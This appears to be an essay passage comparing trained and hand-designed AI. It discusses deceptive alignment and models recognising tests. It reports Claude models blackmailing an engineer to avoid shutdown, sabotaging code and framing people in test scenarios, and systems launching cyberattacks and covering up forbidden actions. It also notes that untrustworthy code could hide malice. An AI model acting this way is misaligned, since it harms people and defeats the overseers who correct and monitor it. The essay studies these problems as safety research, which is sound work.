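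So the remedy is easy if the makers know which property to vary. But in real training data, many properties go together, and the makers don't know which ones the network uses. The third agent is also still good at navigating mazes. Hubinger and colleagues worry about this combination, in which a system's abilities carry over to new situations but its intended goal does not. A system that lost its abilities too would usually do less harm.

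A capable enough learned optimizer might also work out what its trainers are scoring. If it has a different goal and expects a bad score to make them change its weights, scoring well protects that goal for the time being. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. Good behaviour in training would then be very weak evidence about the system's goal. In 2024, Ngo and colleagues likewise warned that highly capable systems trained like the best models of the time could learn to act deceptively for higher reward, and might appear aligned when they weren't.

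### What natural selection got

Natural selection favoured genes for human brains that enjoyed sweet food and sex and cared about infants. It did not produce brains that wanted to spread their genes, partly because nobody had the concept of a gene until the nineteenth century. For most of human history the difference hardly mattered, since people who wanted sex usually had children. Then people invented reliable contraception, and many now have small families even though they understand what natural selection favoured.

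Hubinger and colleagues contrast humans with plants, which carry out responses that selection has already tested. People can plan, so they can do things that selection has never tested, such as building computers. The two objectives can diverge in this new behaviour.

Any technological species that evolved would probably have a similar example in its own history, which might help it foresee the problem. But there are several objections to using the example to predict what training will do.

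Humans have done extremely well by evolution's standard. There are over eight billion of us, far more than of any other great ape. But the gap between what people want and what would spread their genes opened only recently, when technology gave them new options. People worry about a similar gap in machines that have powerful new options.

Evolution was also a crude form of training. It had no foresight, so it couldn't test how our ancestors would respond to contraception before contraception existed. It also selected genes, while gradient descent adjusts a network's connections directly. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information and the brain has roughly a hundred trillion connections, so genes can set only a rough layout and some basic drives. Learning within one lifetime may be a closer match for training. If so, there is less reason to expect a trained system's goals to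 be hard to set, because people often do come to value what they were brought up to value.

Dog breeders, like engineers, have a purpose in mind and can watch the results, and they have produced mostly friendly animals without understanding a dog's brain. Their success may not carry over to an AI system that, unlike a dog, is clever enough to pretend to be friendly while it is being watched.

The last objection seems to me the most important for AI on Earth. Our ancestors had no concept of genes, so selection could not have made them want to spread their genes by attaching a desire to an idea they already had. But a language model already has some grasp of what its makers want before anyone trains it to act on that.

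Together, these objections make natural selection a poor guide to how often training goes wrong, but it still shows that a search can go wrong in this way.

### "Grown, not crafted"

Yudkowsky and Soares use this kind of example to make a more general argument in *Grown, Not Crafted*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that modern AI systems are grown, and therefore violate many assumptions that people usually make about human inventions. If a hand-written program threatens a user, a programmer can look for the line responsible, but nobody wrote such a line in a trained model. Its makers can train it further and test it again, but they can't look up its goals in a design document.

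In their book, they conclude that the goals of a trained system are likely to be odd by-products of its training. They compare these goals to people's taste for calorie-free sweeteners, which grew out of natural selection for finding energy-rich food. An extremely capable machine that pursued such goals would have little reason to leave room for its makers.

Nobody writes the goals of a trained system, but it is disputed whether those goals will therefore be badly wrong. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that AIs with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. For example, the agent that seeks red things has the wrong goal, but it is reliable as long as its makers use it only in mazes where the doors are red.

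This is reassuring only to the extent that the makers can predict which inputs will matter. They can do that for a maze, but it would be harder for a machine that runs companies or invents technology, because the machine would keep creating situations nobody had tested, much as people did when they invented contraceptives.

### Learning from a record, or from reward alone

Another species could train its machines to imitate its own recorded thought, or it could start with a blank network and train it only with rewards, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero. These methods probably differ a lot in how easily the makers can pass on their values.

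To predict what a kind character in a story will say next, a network needs some way to track kindness. *What Even Is This Timeline* describes how a model trained to predict the whole internet builds up knowledge of people, language and morality that nobody knows how to program. The model's trainers then only have to point to the part they want. Anthropic tries to do this with what it calls a constitution, a long document in ordinary English about the character it hopes its Claude models will have. One reader of the essay estimated that human values would take up a few gigabytes. At thirty pages, or about 100 kilobytes, the document would be tens of thousands of times smaller than the values it points to.

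A machine that learned from reward alone would have no such store of concepts. AlphaZero learns concepts that help it win, and knowing about people doesn't help. A more general agent, trained in a rich simulation or in the real world, might learn a great deal about its makers, but only in order to predict them, as it would the weather. Its makers couldn't ask it to be kind until they had connected the word to something it had learned. They would also have to teach each value through rewards, which, as Turing noticed, carry very little information.

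Knowing about values is not the same as having them, of course. A good con artist understands honesty. Two agents could share exactly the same picture of the world, receive different rewards and end up fighting each other. Imitation does better than that picture suggests because recorded thought contains plans and judgements as well as facts, so a network that learns to continue it learns to continue the valuing too. (Brain emulation would copy a person's values along with the person, even if nobody could read either.)

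Human writing also contains liars and tyrants. A network that can write one kind of character can write the others, so its trainers have to select one and make the network keep to it. Models also learn from the many stories people have written about machines that turn on their makers.

What a machine learns by imitating a species' writing depends on what the species wrote. If its members recorded their conclusions but never their reasons, the machine would learn less about how they decide things. If they wrote mostly propaganda, it would learn the wrong things. A species with no written record could still have its machines imitate recordings of its members' behaviour.

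The two methods can also be combined, as they are in today's language models. The more training by reward the makers add after imitation, the less certain it is that the system will keep the values it picked up from imitation.

### Whether trained minds resemble their makers

One hopeful view is that trained networks and brains facing similar problems should develop similar concepts, because there are only so many efficient ways to represent the physical world. Vision gives this some support. The first layer of AlexNet learned to detect edges at particular angles, as cells in a cat's visual cortex do, though nobody programmed it to. Another reason to expect this of language models is that they learn from text that people wrote.

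Soares expects nearly the opposite about values. He thinks evolved species would share more values with one another than with systems built by anything like current training, because similar processes would have pushed them in similar directions. For example, social animals that can't calculate exactly what each favour is worth may evolve a general concern for others, which then spreads beyond their families. A trained system has had no relatives, rivals or young. He is very unsure about this, and thinks some evolved species might share almost none of our values.

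These views are less opposed than they look, because similar concepts don't guarantee similar goals. Humans have nearly identical brains and live in the same world, but they still go to war. People who expect convergence can accept this and still believe that concepts converge.

For the makers, the important question is whether their machines resemble *them*. If they train the machines by imitation, the machines have a connection to them that two separately evolved species would lack, so Soares's comparison may be too pessimistic. If they train by reward alone, only the shared physical world pushes the machines toward their makers' ideas, and it is much more likely to lead them to concepts such as edges and objects than to mercy.

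### Small lessons with large effects

Experiments on current models show that training often teaches something other than what the examples seem to contain. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users code with security holes and didn't mention them. When they then asked it a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20% of its answers were badly misaligned, including some that said AI should enslave people. The original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class.

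The code was the same in both cases, but the examples implied different things about the sort of assistant that would write them. *What Even Is This Timeline* gives two similar cases. In one, models trained on innocuous biographical facts about Hitler later endorsed Nazi politics. In the other, trainers told models not to cheat on their training tasks but rewarded them for cheating, and the models later sabotaged code to make future cheating easier. When the trainers instead told the model beforehand that cheating was acceptable, it did not go on to sabotage code.

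One good habit may also improve a model's whole character, just as one bad habit can damage it. Anthropic's constitution relies on this, and the essay quotes its concern that a rule such as always recommending professional help in emotional conversations could teach a model to care more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to.

### What *Teaching Claude Why* found

Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem by testing several ways of making good behaviour generalise. They measured how often a model misbehaved in scenarios designed to elicit blackmail, research sabotage, or framing someone for a crime.

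The researchers first wrote thousands of scenarios very similar to those in the test, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model refused to misbehave, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then produced responses in which the model also reasoned about its ethics and values. Training on these cut the rate to about 3%, and a dataset nearly three times the size cut it to about 1%.

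In another dataset, a *user* faces a dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of this worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the scenarios that resembled the test. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate went back up to 19%.

Training on the advice data also led to better results on a broader audit. This is stronger evidence than the test scores, because a model can score well on the test and behave badly elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. It had learned something closer to "don't do this in stories like these", which is the same problem as in the red door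 example, in a system with far more weights.

Kutasov and colleagues also think the bad behaviour arises because, when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned from human text, including science fiction about misbehaving machines. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. So they trained models on documents about the constitution and on invented stories in which an AI behaves well. In one comparison, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment with a small model, the improvement lasted through further training by reward, but that training aimed at harmlessness and so was unlikely to undo it.

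This is good evidence that trainers can influence what a model learns as well as how it scores. It also supports the idea that a written record passes on values, both good and bad. But the tests cover a limited range of situations, and Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why some of their methods work. After training, the models still gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?", which suggests they hadn't fully taken on the character.

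### Less encouraging results

Seven months later, another team at the same company was more pessimistic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be right, because Kutasov and colleagues were reporting the best methods they had found after trying many.

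Lindsey also mentions cases outside the laboratory in which Claude and other systems launched cyberattacks on real people and systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Anthropic investigated such incidents and found no single root cause. Its audits before release had not detected misalignment this severe. The company has since added tests for these behaviours, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the rules. Anthropic also found that biased reasoning had become less common in newer models.

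Machines may soon do more of the work of setting a trained system's goals. Anthropic had automated researchers try to repair ten alignment failures and described the results as early positive signs. The company did not test whether the repairs would survive a lot of further training on other tasks.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) judged most language models of the time to be "pretty well aligned". If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want on careful reflection and what a typical person would, he thought he would probably pick Claude. He was still very worried about future systems. It is reasonable to hold both views if the problem gets harder as models become more able to plan, to recognize tests and to act in situations where nobody has tested them.

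### What researchers can read

If behaviour can't reveal a system's goals, its makers need to look inside it. People are much better at this than they were a few years ago, but no one can yet read a large model's goals directly.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate a model's activations into English. An activation is the list of numbers a network holds at one point while it processes text. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. The researchers train both copies to make the rebuilt numbers as accurate as possible. After training, the rebuilt numbers account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

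The researchers tried this on a rhyming couplet whose first line is about grabbing a carrot. The description mentioned a rabbit before Claude Opus 4.6 had written any of the second line. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, then converted it back into numbers and used those to nudge the model. "Mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes, though the nudge worked only about half the time.

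Researchers have also used the method to find faults. An early version of the same model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to training data in which only the questions had been translated into English.

But the descriptions sometimes invent details. A description produced from a passage about a dynasty may name a king who isn't in the passage. The training only rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't require the words to be true, so setting the goals of the tool that reads a trained system is hard in some of the same ways as setting the goals of the system itself.

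One important use of the method is to check whether a model registers that it is being tested but doesn't say so. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a newsletter-style summary of recent research, the method found signs of this at rates above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those, the model never mentioned it in writing. The method also gave a rate of about 4% in ordinary use, so a result just above 5% means little by itself. Better evidence is that the rate fell when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the tests more realistic. If models can often recognize tests, that may partly explain low rates of bad behaviour, including those in *Teaching Claude Why*.

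Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is much more optimistic about reading networks. He works at the interpretability company Goodfire and looked at neurons, the individual units in a network. In a project he started at OpenAI in 2023, researchers could interpret about 1.7% of a model's neurons by their most generous measure. In preliminary audits of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% remain a mystery. (He counts a neuron's positive and negative responses separately.)

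Cammarata thinks researchers mistook the ordinary growth of a neuron's job for a tangle of unrelated jobs. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls his view a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on what counts as one job. If he is right, opacity may be more a stage in a species' understanding than a permanent feature of trained systems. But a species could know what nearly every neuron responds to and still not know what the neurons do together, just as someone could know every employee's job without knowing what the company plans to do next year.

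Other researchers have scaled back their aims. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate safety problems. Lindsey reports a similar change at Anthropic, where the main aim used to be to understand fully how networks work. Anthropic's tools continue to improve. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes a method that more reliably identifies the intermediate ideas a model uses in its reasoning.

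Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this easier source of information may be getting less reliable. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. As models reason more without writing it out, their makers will depend more on tools that read activations.

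### What carries over to other species

The red-door problem arises whenever someone sees a mind's behaviour in some situations and has to guess what it will do in the rest, so it doesn't depend on human brains, silicon or gradient descent. Gao and Wolitzky study it in *Training for Alignment* (2026), using an economic model that covers children and new employees as well as AI. In the model, a principal (a parent, firm or developer) can train an agent in only some situations. The agent behaves as trained in those, but the training also shifts its preferences, which it follows everywhere else.

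In an example with invented numbers, an agent's choices are 4 units too high in every situation, and its maker can train it in half of them. Training also moves the error in the other half of situations halfway from 4 toward the error in the trained half. If the maker trains perfect behaviour, the errors are 0 in the trained half and 2 in the other, so the average squared error is 2. If the maker instead trains the agent to aim 0.8 units too low, the error in the other half falls to 1.6, and the average squared error also falls to 1.6. Gao and Wolitzky find that the best training overcorrects in this way.

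The benefit of generalization depends on knowing that the agent's errors are connected across situations. If any pattern of bias is possible, training might correct the agent only in the situations it covers. Gao and Wolitzky show that generalization then has no value, and the maker can do no better than to train the most important situations directly. A sufficiently pessimistic maker may even do best not to train at all. They also find that easily changed preferences are an advantage when the maker knows the range of possible biases and that range includes full alignment. Otherwise, this flexibility can do harm.

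This gives another reason to expect imitation to be safer than reward alone. A species that trains a machine on its own thought has at least a rough idea of what the machine might turn into, because it has met most of those characters before. With a blank start, it has much less idea. (It could also restrict the possibilities by building networks to be readable in the first place.)

Skill would also help a species set a system's goals. People found by trial and error that advice about dilemmas taught Claude more than examples of refusing blackmail. A species with a good theory of generalization might have predicted this.

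A patient species could study each machine for decades before trusting it with anything important. That would reveal many simple faults. For example, if a machine had learned to seek red things instead of doors, its makers would notice when it eventually ignored a blue door. Long study would be much less likely to expose a machine that behaved well because its makers were still watching, since it could keep behaving well for as long as they watched.

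## Transparent designed systems

The designers of a transparent system would write its goals themselves, so they could read those goals from the start instead of inferring them from decades of good behaviour. People on Earth worked on this kind of AI for several decades. They could read the programs they built, but the programs contained too little knowledge and could not perceive the world.

### A reasoner with three rules

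Suppose a mechanic wants a program that diagnoses cars, and writes three rules for it:

1. If the engine won't turn over and the headlights are dim, the battery is flat.
2. If the battery is flat and the car ran for an hour today, the alternator isn't charging the battery.
3. If the alternator isn't charging the battery, check the belt that drives it.

The program keeps a list of facts. It looks for a rule whose conditions are all on the list, adds that rule's conclusion, and repeats until no rule adds anything new. A driver types in that the engine won't turn over, the headlights are dim and the car ran for an hour today. Rule 1 lets the program add that the battery is flat. With that fact on the list, rule 2 applies, and then rule 3, so the program tells the driver to check the belt.

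If the driver asks why, the program can print the rules it used. If the mechanic decides that rule 2 is wrong, one edit fixes it, and anyone can work out which conclusions will change.

The loop that applies the rules contains nothing about cars, so it would work just as well with rules about infections. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that used about 500 rules to choose antibiotics. Medical evidence is rarely conclusive, so each rule had a number indicating how strongly its conditions supported its conclusion. If one rule supported a particular bacterium with strength 0.6 and another with strength 0.5, MYCIN combined them as 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8. Anyone can follow this calculation, but it can still be wrong. For example, if both rules rely on the same symptom, it counts that symptom twice.

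In a 1979 evaluation, eight specialists rated treatments for ten meningitis cases without knowing who or what had proposed them. They rated 65% of MYCIN's proposals acceptable, compared with 62.5% for the best of five medical faculty members. Even so, hospitals never adopted MYCIN for routine care.

### What the rules cost

Programs like MYCIN became known as expert systems. The hardest part of building one was getting the rules, because experts often can't say how they reach a decision. A programmer would interview them, write rules, try the rules on real cases, and come back with a list of mistakes. Edward Feigenbaum, who led much of this work at Stanford, considered getting the rules the bottleneck of the approach.

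Keeping the rules correct also took a lot of work. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called XCON to check that customers' orders included all the parts they needed. By the mid-1980s, the company estimated that XCON was saving it about $25 million a year. XCON grew from about 750 rules to more than 6,000, and because the products kept changing, engineers had to change about half of the rules every year, or about 12 every working day. Changing one rule could also affect when others applied.

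Expert systems also failed badly outside their subject. If mud on the headlights makes them look dim, the mechanic's program will still diagnose a battery fault, because it has no rules about mud. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat thought the solution was to write down common sense, and in 1984 he started a project called Cyc to do this. An often-told story from its early days illustrates the difficulty. Cyc's database included the fact that people have no electrical parts, so when it was given the information that a man called Fred was shaving with an electric razor, it generated a question about whether Fred was still a person while he shaved.

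In 1986, Lenat estimated that Cyc would need 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. By the 2020s it held about 30 million rules and facts, which had taken about 2,000 person-years and $200 million. At 2,000 working hours a year, he had expected each entry to take almost three hours, but the average was about eight minutes. Many of the entries are simple facts, so this comparison overstates the gain in speed. The project took more work than he estimated because he had badly underestimated how much there was to write.

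Drawing conclusions from so many entries was hard too. If ten rules could apply at each step, there are ten billion possible ten-step arguments, and most don't reach a useful conclusion. Cyc's engineers added more than a thousand special-purpose reasoning modules to keep it fast. Companies, hospitals and government agencies found uses for Cyc. But Lenat had hoped it would eventually contain enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading, and it never became generally intelligent.

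At about 20 tokens per entry, Cyc's 30 million entries come to 600 million tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 26,000 times as much text, which other people had already written. A patient species could hire a thousand times as many people as Lenat did. Cyc is some evidence that hiring that many would not be enough, because it grew to 120 times as many entries as he planned without producing the result he expected.

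Someone also has to turn the world into symbols before any rule can apply. In the mechanic's program, the driver does this by typing that the headlights are dim. A camera would supply perhaps 36 million numbers for one photograph, and none of them means "dim". The same headlight gives different numbers at noon and at night, or from the left and the right. People never managed to write good rules for turning such numbers into words, and trained networks now do this.

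### Would a wiser civilization have managed it?

In *What Even Is This Timeline*, Zack Davis imagines engineers who understand every part of the brain and can write code to do each part's job. Davis calls the plan so ambitious that it looks completely intractable, but points out that general AI also looked intractable fifteen years earlier, when people worried about alignment could expect to leave the problem to their genetically engineered grandchildren. Davis's mature civilization is therefore more like a species that waits until it is smarter than like Cyc with a larger staff.

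Someone can also want readable minds without believing in the old rule-based methods. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that he didn't expect rule-based systems to become generally intelligent even on a computer the size of the moon.

In a comment on Davis's next post, *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude’s Constitution*, a reader argued that no readable version of a general mind exists, so no civilization could have built one. The reader complained that people who wish for one haven't learned the main lesson of deep learning.

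According to the reader, early researchers saw computers do calculus, which people find hard, and assumed that easy things such as walking would soon follow. Later they took compilers as their model. A compiler turns a programmer's instructions into machine code by applying simple grammatical rules, and the result can surprise the programmer. But if a robot is asked to go downstairs and fetch milk from the fridge, its rules for solving problems, however good they are, can't start until something has found the stairs, the fridge and the jug in a raw image. The reader credits this point to Allen Newell's last lecture. The history supports the conclusion that people can't hand-write the rules for finding these objects. The reader goes further and concludes that rules could not do the job even in principle, but a trained vision network is itself a program that follows arithmetic rules, so such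 rules do exist.

The reader's main argument concerns ordinary software. The computing pioneer Alan Kay has complained that Microsoft Windows and Office take some 400 million lines of code, far more than he thinks their functions need. The reader used to agree, but now thinks most of the code is necessary. The typesetting program TeX does much of what Word does with a small fraction of the code, because it makes its users learn strict rules. Word lets people put nearly anything anywhere, as they could on paper, so its programmers had to handle an enormous number of situations.

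The reader thinks a general mind is like Word in this respect. The laws of physics may be short, but a full description of the universe must also include its vast starting state. A mind that copes with the world therefore needs a huge store of particular facts and habits, and only the procedure that learned them can be described briefly. The reader expects the same of brains. Neuroscientists might discover what each region learns to predict and which regions it connects to, and there would be nothing more to find.

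### Replies to the argument

People wrote the 400 million lines of code in Windows and Office, and other people read and repair them every day, so they are an awkward example for someone who thinks large minds must be unreadable. Another reader in the same discussion argued that Word relies on a fairly small number of ideas that programmers reuse, such as standard ways to store a long text so that it is quick to edit. Most of the messy detail matters only locally, so an engineer who wants to change one feature can learn the general structure and the details of that part, and ignore the rest. Nobody can yet do this with an arbitrary part of a large language model.

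A third reader pointed out that researchers sometimes find clean structure inside trained networks. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle. To work out what day comes two days after Saturday, a model can move two-sevenths of the way around the circle, from Saturday to Monday. The circle formed during training without anyone designing it, and no one would guess it was there from a list of the weights. The same reader admitted that the rest of such a network is still poorly understood, since researchers have clear models of only a few individual abilities and nothing close to a theory of the whole.

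The long reply answered that confusion can come from the thing being studied as well as from the people studying it. A network's organizing principle might take 500 million numbers to state and be impossible to put into sentences a person could read. That is possible, but no one has shown it for any actual network. DeepMind's Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with a quarter of the weights, so Gopher, at least, was larger than its abilities required. But Chinchilla is no easier to read. Biologists can't read a brain's design from the human genome either, so a short description can be as hard to understand as a long one.

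If the long reply is right, it is bad news for safety. The third reader said that in such a world people could never understand a machine well enough to feel safe letting it be more intelligent than everyone else. A reader of Davis's earlier essay went further, saying that human-level intelligence is probably "illegible", that no one can therefore control it rigorously, and that people shouldn't build a superhuman version. The long reply's author thinks there are ways to align AI without understanding its parts. These might show that the system ends up in roughly the right region, but they would not give the assurance engineers have about a rocket's exact position.

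### Where the complexity is

This dispute is easier to judge if we separate what a mind knows from how it reasons and what it wants. In a navigation program, for example, the map may contain hundreds of millions of stretches of road, and the world's roads are too irregular for a shorter description to do. But the method that finds the best route takes only a few dozen lines of code, and has worked the same way since the 1950s. The goal is even shorter. It is to minimize the total expected travel time, and a user who hates toll roads can add a penalty for them.

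No one has read the whole map, and no one needs to, because each entry can be understood on its own. A driver who finds a closed bridge can report it, and an editor can correct the entry. The long reply gives good reasons to think that a general mind needs something as large as this map, but weaker reasons to think that the method and the goal must also be large.

Even so, a general mind might not divide neatly into knowledge, reasoning and goals. In chess, recognizing a dangerous position takes both knowledge and skill at reasoning, and a trained network mixes the two. Much of what people call reasoning may consist of thousands of habits that each suit a particular subject, as Cyc's thousand special modules suggest. Goals can also depend on knowledge. "Shortest time" needs only a clock, but "don't frighten the passengers" needs an understanding of fear, and even if that goal is written in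 readable form, it is only as clear as the system's concept of fear.

The chess program Stockfish used no neural network until 2020. Volunteers proposed small changes to its code and kept those that won more games. Over several years it gained more than 700 points on the Elo scale that ranks players, enough for the later version to score about 98% against the earlier one, while its code stayed about the same length. So a program can become much better without becoming much harder to read. But in 2020 the developers added a small trained network because it judged positions better than their handwritten rules, which they later removed. People can still read the code that searches for moves, but not how the network judges positions.

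### Guaranteed safe AI

Designers may not need to understand a whole system if they can prove that it won't do certain things. In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues called a family of such proposals *guaranteed safe AI*. Each proposal has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world; a safety specification, which defines acceptable outcomes; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. If certainty isn't possible, the verifier can instead set an upper limit on the probability of failure.

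For example, suppose an AI system runs the drain of a tank that holds 100 litres.

- The world model is that up to 3 litres flow in each minute, and that the open drain removes 5.
- The specification is that the tank must never overflow.
- A simple override opens the drain for the next minute whenever the tank holds 90 litres or more. Otherwise the AI can do as it likes.

If the tank holds less than 90 litres at the start of a minute, it will hold less than 93 at the end. If it holds between 90 and 93, the drain will be open and the level will fall by at least 2. So a tank that starts below 90 litres never reaches 93. The verifier can check this argument without knowing anything about the AI, which could be a completely opaque network.

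If a storm brings 12 litres a minute, or leaves block the drain, the tank can overflow even though the proof contains no mistake, because the world model it relied on was wrong.

People can write a good world model for a tank in one sentence. A system that runs a company or gives medical advice would need a model that covered human beings, and if the world consists mostly of particulars, as the long reply argues, an accurate model of it will be huge. People could train the model instead of writing it, but then they might not be able to read it, and the proof would depend on a model they couldn't check. The specification is just as hard to write, because "nobody should come to harm" is harder to state precisely than "the tank must not overflow."

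So this approach seems most promising for machines with narrow jobs in places that engineers already understand, such as power grids, aircraft and factories. A cautious species could do a lot with such machines, but it is less clear that they would ever amount to a mind more capable than its makers.

### Networks that are easier to read

Another option is to keep training but force the network to stay simple. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), using small language models trained on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, from all the weights to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so the network can't easily spread one idea over many neurons.

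Researchers wrote 20 simple tasks and, for each one, looked for the smallest part of a model that could do it, called a circuit. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

In one task, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron responds to any quotation mark. A second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the network, an attention mechanism uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model writes. The circuit has 12 parts and nine connections. The model could still do the task when the researchers froze everything else in the network at its average value, but it did badly when they removed only the circuit.

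A second circuit shows that this kind of understanding can help researchers predict a model's mistakes. To decide whether a list is inside another list, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. This average shrinks as the text grows, so the researchers expected the model to make mistakes on long lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

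*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the weights left in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, which isn't true of ordinary networks.

This readability worsens performance and requires extra computation. For a network of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger networks improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues could not keep their models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Llama 3.1 has roughly ten thousand times as many. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think such models are unlikely ever to match the best ones. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still lists the limit on size and the extra computation as unsolved problems.

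A researcher also needed about a day to understand each of three circuits, which the team had chosen because they looked simple. If a capable model had a million such circuits (an invented number), understanding them all at that rate would take 4,000 person-years, twice the work that went into Cyc. Machines could do much of that work, but the makers would then need a reason to trust those machines.

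A species whose AI companies didn't have to compete might accept much worse performance in return for readable models. It would still train its AI, but it could read the result.

### Software that trained models write

Trained models can now write readable programs, which removes one of the obstacles that stopped Cyc. To estimate how much code a mind might need, suppose a person learns one new concept every minute, day and night, for 20 years, or about 10 million concepts. At ten lines of code each, they would take 100 million lines, a quarter of Kay's figure for Windows and Office. A large company could produce that much with today's models. It is harder to know whether concepts can be divided into ten-line pieces at all, because even if "mud" can be written that way, a sense of when a friend is upset might not be.

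No one has yet produced a readable mind this way, but people have used trained models to produce software with unusually strong guarantees. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse), in work with Theorem, a company that specializes in such proofs. Experts used to spend years on proofs about software, including about 20 person-years on seL4, the core of an operating system.

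The team started with fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether any makes it crash. These tests can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, since the number of possible 64-megabyte inputs alone has about 154 million digits. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the team automatically turned each test into a precise statement that no input up to 64 megabytes would make the program fail. Claude then had to prove the statement. Along the way, it found and prepared repairs for hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed, including one in a widely used library that let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them.

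*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes proofs that would take a person about 25 working years to read, at one line a second for eight hours a day. Nobody has to read them, because a program called Rocq checks every step against a small set of logical rules. People can therefore accept the result without trusting Claude or knowing how it found the proofs.

They do have to trust the checker, the description of the computer, and the statement that Claude proved. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantees cover 239 ways into the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of one type of chip and operating system, and that they show only that the programs finish without crashing, misusing memory or failing their own internal checks, so a sorting program that threw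 away every list and returned nothing would pass.

Theorem has tried to reduce the human part of the work further. In its *lf-lean*, people write one program that generates the specification for every task of a certain kind, in this case translating from the language of one proof checker, Rocq, into that of another, Lean. People check the generator once, however many translations the AI then produces, and the company reports that this was 350 times faster than verifying them by hand. The method works because the definition of a faithful translation is the same in every case. A generator for "acts the way its makers would want" would be much harder to write.

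Readable code can also mislead its readers. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers competed to write programs that looked innocent but did something malicious, ideally through what looked like an honest mistake. An untrustworthy AI could do the same, and a hundred million lines of code would give it plenty of places to hide things. Strict rules for writing code would help. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, for instance, requires programmers to put a fixed limit on nearly every loop so that an automatic checker can confirm that it ends. Proofs also help, but only against dangers that someone thought to put in the specification.

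All this work relies on an opaque system to produce the transparent one. If a species needs a trained mind cleverer than itself to write a readable mind, then its first route was training, by the definition used here, and it has to deal with the opaque mind before it gets the readable one. But it might need only a modest trained system that programs well and poses no threat. A species that trained nothing more capable, and spent a few centuries inspecting the code such systems wrote for it, could still reach a transparent mind first.

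### What readable goals would provide

The makers of a designed system can look up its goal and change it without guessing what else retraining would alter. They can also check whether the code makes the system act differently when they are watching. If it does not, good behaviour under observation is much better evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. This check addresses the kind of deception that long study of a trained machine would probably miss.

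But the makers need to be able to read more than the goal. Suppose a maze-running robot has the instruction "go to the door" in plain code but uses a trained network to recognize doors. If the network saw only red doors in training, it may have learned to detect red things instead, so the makers can read the goal and still be wrong about what the robot will do. The difficulty of turning pixels into symbols, which once made hand-built systems useless, can also make them unsafe.

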